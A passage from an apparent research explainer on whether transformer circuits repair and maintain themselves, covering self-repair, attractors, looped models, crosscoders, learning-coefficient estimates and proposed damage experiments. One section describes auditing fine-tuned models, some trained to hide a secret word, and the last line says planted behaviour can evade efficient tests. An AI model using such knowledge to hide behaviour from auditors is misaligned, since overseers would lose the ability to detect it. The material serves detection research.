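Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small developed its backup behaviour because of dropout, which trains a network to work with some of its parts disabled. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout may strengthen it in models that use it.

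Without dropout, every component is present in every training pass, so the loss never measures what would happen if one were missing. Weights that only mattered when another component was missing would get no gradient, and weight decay would shrink them. Components that carry out repairs must therefore be useful in some other way, unless training sometimes breaks parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues call this possibility "natural dropout" and present it as conjecture.

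Copy suppression does seem to have another use. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rose above its final level partway through the layers and then fell. Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression corrects this overshoot. Suppression and the overshoot broadly developed together across training checkpoints, which fits the suggestion but doesn't establish it.

Correction of this kind is common in unablated models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write partly against the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). OLMo 7B showed no consistent such pattern 5% of the way through training. The pattern had begun to appear by 21% and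 then grew stronger despite weight decay, so it probably helps to lower the loss.

The correction also depends on the previous layer's output. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled that output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, some layers wrote in its direction and partly replaced it. This looks like self-repair, although the researchers caution that it may have a separate cause. Correction between neighbouring layers can't be the only source of self-repair, because GPT-2 models repair themselves without it.

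Models can also recover from damaged inputs without being trained to. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) trained small transformers on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted some of the numbers in a test sequence. The models often still predicted the right continuation. These sequences are redundant, and anything that learns to use all the available evidence will tolerate losing some of it. Accuracy fell to 50% at a corruption level of 40%. After further training on corrupted sequences, it didn't fall that far until the corruption level reached 90%. Training directly for tolerance therefore produces more of it than arises as a side effect.

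These results make it more likely that self-repair is a side effect of functions that are useful in the intact model. Training maintains the components involved because they lower the loss when nothing is missing.

### Attractors

Self-repair lasts for one forward pass. Activity can last longer if a system feeds its output back into itself, and it may then have an attractor, a state to which a repeated process returns after a small disturbance. The simplest case is a single neuron with the rule

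x → tanh(2x)

The function tanh squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. Starting at 0.1, the neuron's activity goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and settles near 0.96. If a disturbance then lowers it to 0.5, it returns to 0.95 in three steps. Any negative start leads to −0.96 instead, so the neuron can store one bit. Zero is also a fixed point, which the rule leaves unchanged, but it isn't an attractor because a small displacement from it roughly doubles at each step.

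The neuron's activity is self-maintaining because its activity at each step keeps it active at the next. Recovery from disturbances isn't enough to show this, since the rule x → 0.5x + 0.48 also settles at 0.96 and recovers, but depends on a constant outside input of 0.48. Without that input, the activity halves at every step.

Attractors can form in trained networks without being part of the training objective. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020) trained autoencoders with many more weights than they needed to fit their examples, then repeatedly fed the output back in as input. The outputs converged to training examples, which had become attractors. Networks trained to turn each example into the next in a sequence could store whole sequences in a similar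 way.

The loss only required the autoencoder to leave each training example unchanged. A network that left every input unchanged would have met this requirement but had no attractors, because disturbances would never shrink. The attraction comes from the kind of solution that training tends to find, so here too the network shows a form of recovery that the loss didn't require.

Recurrent networks use feedback in normal operation. To remember a quantity such as an angle, a network needs a continuous range of stable states instead of two. The simplest version is a neuron with the rule x → wx and a feedback weight w of exactly 1, which holds any value forever. Any error in w makes the stored value drift, but if the error is small, the drift is slow. With w = 0.999, the neuron still holds 90% of the value after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

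Ságodi and colleagues (2024) show in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* that this pattern is general. Small changes to a network's equations usually destroy a continuous attractor, but they leave behind a set of states along which activity drifts slowly, and the size of the change sets an upper limit on the memory error. The recurrent networks they trained to remember continuous quantities learned approximate solutions of this kind. After a disturbance to the weights, nothing moves w back to 1, but the memory remains useful because it degrades slowly.

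### Why an ordinary transformer is different

Each layer of an ordinary transformer runs once per token, so a head's output can't return to the same head within a forward pass. A disturbance may shrink from one layer to the next, but the layers have different weights and the pass soon ends.

While generating text, a transformer also keeps a cache of activations from earlier tokens, which its attention heads use to find and copy information. Information in the cache only moves upwards through the layers, so the cache alone can't form a loop. What layer 10 writes at one token can affect layer 11 at the next token and layer 12 at the one after that, but it can get back to layer 10 only through the token that the model outputs.

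The text also determines everything in the cache. If we deleted the cache and ran the model on the same text again, we would get the same activations, apart from rounding. Attention heads can read a cached activation for thousands of tokens, but it lasts because nothing changes it. In ordinary generation, activity can therefore keep itself going only by affecting the text.

### Models that loop

Looped transformers pass the residual stream through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four such models for 128 loops on mathematical word problems. Three of them (Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops) quickly approached a fixed point, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting.

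In the three stable models, the residual stream still changes from layer to layer, but its value after each layer is stable, so each loop repeats the same series of states. The attention patterns settle as well, because each head keeps receiving nearly the same input.

*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) describes another looped model, whose activity nearly returned to the same state every four loops, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes "Attractor Models", which are designed to reach a fixed point. They repeat a module until the state almost stops changing, instead of for a set number of loops.

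Whether this activity maintains itself is less clear. Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama all use input injection, which means that they feed the original input back in at every loop. Blayney and colleagues write the update, for models that don't normalise the residual stream, as

new x = Ax + Be + R

Here x is the state, e is the input, A and B are matrices, and R is the non-linear part. In the converted Llama, the linear part Ax in the long run shrinks a disturbance to about 48% of its previous size with each loop. At that rate, under 3% would remain after five loops. Without injection, A would leave the disturbance unchanged. As in the rule x → 0.5x + 0.48, the state recovers partly because the same outside input arrives at every step.

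Looped models can have this stability without training. Blayney and colleagues also tested 12-layer looped models with random weights, and most versions with input injection settled into a fixed point. No version without it was truly stable. A trained model's fixed point may still depend on learned circuits, but the existence of a fixed point is weak evidence for them.

A fixed point also reveals little about how the model reached it. Once the state has stopped changing, skipping a loop makes no difference, and every later loop looks the same. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) points out that measurements taken at this stage therefore provide no information about the earlier loops, which did the computation. The paper's 64 looped models all had perfect accuracy on problems like those in training, but their accuracy on longer ones ranged from 0% to 100%.

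### Cycles in generated text

In an ordinary transformer, a feedback loop has to run through the text it generates. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Although a text can be paraphrased in an enormous number of ways, the models soon began to alternate among a few versions. Changing the prompt or the settings from round to round disturbed these cycles only slightly.

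Alternating between different models had little effect either. Because the models share no weights or activations and only text passes between them, the cycle can't depend on one model's circuit keeping itself active. More likely, the models learned similar wording preferences from similar data, so each turns a given version into roughly the same next version.

An individual circuit could sometimes sustain itself through the text the model generates. If a model happens to repeat a phrase, an induction head makes the next token of the phrase more likely. If the model outputs that token, the repeated passage gets longer and gives the head another match to act on. The head's activity would then help produce the input that keeps it active. But if the model kept repeating the phrase after someone ablated the head, the repetition would be stable without depending on that head.

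## How self-maintenance could be detected

A single checkpoint can't show what keeps a circuit in place, so researchers have to track the circuit through training, then interfere with it and observe the effect on further training.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the differences between separately trained sparse autoencoders by learning one set of features for several checkpoints at once.

Researchers run the same text through every checkpoint and record the activations at one layer. An encoder combines these into a single list of feature activations, f. A separate decoder for each checkpoint c then tries to rebuild that checkpoint's activations, a_c:

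f = σ(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + b)

rebuilt a_c = D_c f + b_c

The matrices E and D and the constants b are learned, and σ sets weak features to zero. A penalty keeps most features inactive and discourages large decoder weights. If a feature isn't useful at a checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its weights in that checkpoint's decoder almost to zero, so the size of these weights shows how strong the feature is at each checkpoint.

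In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints. Some features existed before training. They dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. The drop and recovery look like a return after a disturbance, but a crosscoder doesn't show what caused them.

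Most other features began to form around step 1,000, and most of these stayed above a minimum strength for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This doesn't mean they lasted for 60% of training, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints came from before step 10,000. The direction representing a feature kept rotating slowly after step 1,000, so a feature can last while the activations that carry it change.

In a test of subject-verb agreement, three features were each the largest contributor at different points in training. Ablating a few tens of features disrupted the model's performance, which is better evidence that the features matter than their strength alone.

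*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared two or three checkpoints at a time in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B. It estimated how much ablating each feature would hurt subject-verb agreement at each checkpoint. A checkpoint's share is its estimate divided by the feature's total over all the checkpoints compared. In Pythia, a feature for the token *man* had shares of 0.52 after 1 billion training tokens, 0.01 after 4 billion and 0.46 after 286 billion.

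The shares measure only this feature's effect on agreement, so they can't establish that it disappeared and came back. It may have been active throughout without affecting the verb. Few features followed this pattern, and those that did were generally harder to interpret. Three checkpoints also can't show when the change happened, let alone whether the feature contributed to its own return.

### The local learning coefficient

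The local learning coefficient describes the loss around a checkpoint rather than the features inside the model. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many weight settings give the same predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) adapted the theory's main measure of complexity to a single point in weight space.

The coefficient λ describes how the volume of nearby weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum depends on ε. As ε gets smaller, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. λ is higher when fewer directions leave the loss nearly unchanged.

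In the earlier network with two weights, the loss was ½(a + b − 2)², so every pair that adds to 2 is equally good. The settings with a loss below ε form a strip along that line. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the strip 10 times narrower, so λ is ½. If the loss instead fixed both weights, for example at 1 each, the region would be a disc. The same change in ε would make its area 100 times smaller, so λ would be 1.

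Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network. The usual estimate, as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes it, starts with one checkpoint and a set of examples. A sampling program makes many random changes to the weights, favouring settings that have a low loss and stay close to the checkpoint. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

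Here n is the number of examples, and β controls how strongly the sampler favours a low loss. Along a direction where the loss is ½hx², the samples average an extra loss of 1/(2nβ), ignoring the bias towards staying close. This average doesn't depend on h, because a steeper curve keeps the samples nearer the minimum. Each curved direction therefore adds ½ to the estimate, and flat directions add nothing.

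*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) divides training into stages based on changes in the coefficient. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages for a small language model. The model first learns common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns. Previous-token heads begin to form in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, but the main change in the fifth is unknown. According to *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), the coefficient usually, but not always, rises during a stage. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have matched these changes to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition.

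### A test against a known circuit

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared the geometry with a circuit they had identified separately. Pythia-1B had to close nested brackets, which requires tracking which ones are open. Using ablation, patching and related tests, they found that 26 of 144 components do this. Removing the information about open brackets from the components that write it lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random information of the same size left accuracy at 58.4–62.6%.

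They then measured how tightly the model's predictions constrained each component's weights. At the final checkpoint, the ranking of all 144 components by estimated coefficient had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of ablation. For brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

Across all 154 checkpoints, when a component's total curvature changed, the effect of ablating it tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost as high, at 0.50, between each component's curvature and the typical ablation effect across the whole model. Most of the match therefore reflects a trend that the components share.

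Counting the strongly curved directions gave a measure more specific to each component than adding up their curvature did. But the count barely tracked the growth of the components in the bracket circuit, with a correlation of 0.09. Once such a component has formed, it grows mostly along directions that are already constrained. The count also depends on the settings, because there is no natural cut-off between curved and flat directions.

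The sampler is another weak point because, under standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. The samples therefore no longer described the area around the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues avoided this by rejecting changes that altered the predictions too much, but they tested this fix on only one model and one artificial task.

Even a perfect estimate of the coefficient wouldn't separate the four mechanisms, because it describes the region around the current weights, not how training reached them. Inert structures are the easiest to recognise, since a dead unit adds nothing to the coefficient. But a circuit that beat a rival because of a head start can be as tightly constrained as one that had no rival.

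### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some of the structure that fine-tuning adds to a model is easy to find if researchers still have the earlier version. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. The others had learned to give bad advice, to hide a secret word in a guessing game or, in one case, to express a love of cats.

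The method is simple:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of unrelated text.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over the samples.
3. Translate the average difference into related tokens, and add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes.

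For a model trained on false baking advice, the tokens included *Culinary*, and the altered model produced recipes in response to unrelated requests.

To measure how informative these traces were, the researchers gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained on. The agent could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified at least the broad topic for 91% of the models and got most of the details right for 30%. An agent without the traces scored 39% and 1% on these measures, even with 50 prompts. Language models graded the answers, which adds some noise.

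The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. When all the fine-tuning documents are about baking, for example, a constant push towards that topic lowers the loss. When the researchers removed the difference from the activations, the loss rose on the fine-tuning data, and in two of the three models they tested it fell on unrelated text. The trace was therefore probably loss-supported during fine-tuning.

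Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents made the trace much weaker. With equal numbers of both, no agent's average grade was above 2 out of 5. The added text sometimes made the models learn the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. Broad chat training left little or no trace. A circuit that forms during ordinary pretraining, among thousands of topics, may be much harder to detect.

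### An experiment to tell the mechanisms apart

All these methods observe structure without showing what preserves it. The following experiment could do that. It is reasoning from the definitions of the four mechanisms, not an established procedure:

1. *Damage the circuit and resume training.* Reset its weights to small random values. In a second copy of the model, reset a random set of weights of the same size and kind, and leave a third copy intact. Train all three on the same batches, and record whether the function returns, how quickly, and in which components.
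2. *Remove the data that reward the circuit.* Continue training an undamaged copy without those examples, for longer than weight decay would need to remove an unused circuit.
3. *Compare the updates with and without the circuit active.* Calculate the update from the same batch twice, once normally and once with the circuit's output replaced by its average. Do this on both the original data and the data without the rewarding examples.

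The reset should not set all the weights to zero, because the zeroed units would get no gradient and even a useful circuit couldn't re-form. A component whose output is replaced by a constant also gets no gradient, so the comparison of updates shows only how the other weights would change. To see the effect on the circuit's own weights, researchers could instead halve its output or block only the part they suspect protects it.

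In the earlier model with two three-weight paths, the losing path's weights were each 0.167 when the winning path had removed nearly all the error. With a weight decay coefficient of 0.01, they then shrink by about 0.0014 per unit of time. If we switch the winning path off, they grow by about 0.026. The winning path's activity therefore keeps the losing path's weights small, and comparing the two updates would show this without another training run.

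The expected results are:

| | After damage | Without the rewarding data | Updates with the circuit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-supported | The function returns, perhaps in other components | It fades | Other weights change to replace the function |
| Inert | It doesn't return | It stays, apart from weight decay | No difference |
| Self-reinforcing | It returns if still ahead; otherwise a rival takes over | It fades | An existing rival grows that otherwise stalls or shrinks |
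| Self-protecting | It may return | It lasts longer than weight decay explains | Training starts to remove it |

Repeating each experiment with several random seeds would help distinguish loss-supported circuits from self-reinforcing ones, which is the hardest distinction to make. If a circuit wins because of a head start, different seeds should produce different winners, and strengthening a rival early in training should change which circuit wins.

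A circuit can survive without the data that rewarded it even if it does nothing to protect itself. It may be inert, or every way of removing it may first raise the loss. Stronger evidence of self-maintenance would be that training removes the circuit when its influence on the updates is blocked, but not otherwise.

Negative name movers in GPT-2 small are attention heads that lower the score of the right name. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, found that these heads grew stronger when the model trained on ordinary IOI sentences. This growth may look like self-protection, but the heads could also lower the loss by keeping the model from being overconfident. The first check would be to ablate them and see whether the training loss rises.

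### Which parts researchers have done

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, ran a version of the damage test. They fine-tuned small language models to recognise names of people, places and organisations, and ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to place names. Then they set the weights of the top half to zero and resumed training. DistilBERT's score for recognising names, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the data.

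After weights were set to zero, the concept of a place name returned mainly in earlier layers, often in neurons that had previously responded to similar concepts. We would expect this of a loss-supported function, since the training data directly rewarded it. But the function may also have moved because setting weights to zero changed where it could be relearned, if this left some neurons without a gradient.

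Lo and colleagues' random control makes their result harder to interpret. In DistilGPT2, removing the same number of random neurons did more damage than removing the selected ones, lowering the score from 0.443 to 0.219. Recovery was also slower, although the score reached 0.453 after eight passes. Lo and colleagues treat the faster recovery after targeted removal as a special property of concept neurons, but a simpler explanation is that the model had less damage to repair.

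Chhabra and colleagues damaged the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by fine-tuning the model on sentences with wrong endings, such as a name that had not appeared before. The name movers lost their ability to copy the right name. After a few passes through correct sentences, the original mechanisms formed again in the same components.

The old heads probably had an advantage because this kind of damage doesn't erase a circuit. In one example, after three passes through the wrong endings, the model still gave *Mary* a logit of 21.70, compared with 21.40 for the next name. Resetting the same heads to random values would show whether they have an advantage even without what the damage left behind.

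Induction also recovers from damage that doesn't target it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* describes models that gained layers during training. Early additions disrupted the attention pattern of the induction heads, but the pattern soon recovered. Most of the strongest induction heads at the end of training came from early ones that the researchers had copied into the new layers.

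Removing the supporting data has a clear precedent in ungrokking, where a generalising circuit disappeared after researchers took away enough training examples. For competition between circuits, the closest precedent is *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), which trained Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters on plain text, then added passages with repeated tokens to teach a new ability. If the passages were added too late, the ability never formed, although the ordinary loss had kept falling.

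Resetting the query and key weights, which determine where heads attend, made the ability learnable again in all six runs, while resetting the value weights, which determine what heads copy, did so in none of six. This suggests that heads that had already learned other attention patterns were blocking the new circuit. But the test measured only whether the ability formed, not the individual updates, and the study is a single-author preprint with few runs per condition.

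### Limits on detection

Superposition makes it hard to damage only one circuit. Resetting a circuit's heads or neurons also removes their other functions, and training may rebuild these components because of those other functions. The random control helps only if it does similar damage to the rest of the model, which the control in DistilGPT2 did not. Researchers would also need to track performance on unrelated tasks.

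Checkpoints can be too far apart to show a quick recovery. Structures also become harder to match over longer gaps. Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern in layer rankings, which agreed less the further apart the checkpoints were. Xu points out that working backwards from the final circuit leaves out every head that had a role early on and then lost it, so the circuit looks more permanent than it was.

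Computing time limits how much researchers can check. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that a crosscoder for three checkpoints takes 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for a single layer of a 1-billion-parameter model. At four hours per checkpoint, covering all 16 layers and 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B would take nearly 10,000 hours. The damage experiment also requires a lot of computation. Training four versions of a model with five seeds each, for 10,000 steps per run, takes 200,000 steps, or 1.4 full Pythia training runs, to test one circuit at one point in training.

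Finally, cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can plant behaviour in certain models that no efficient test can find.
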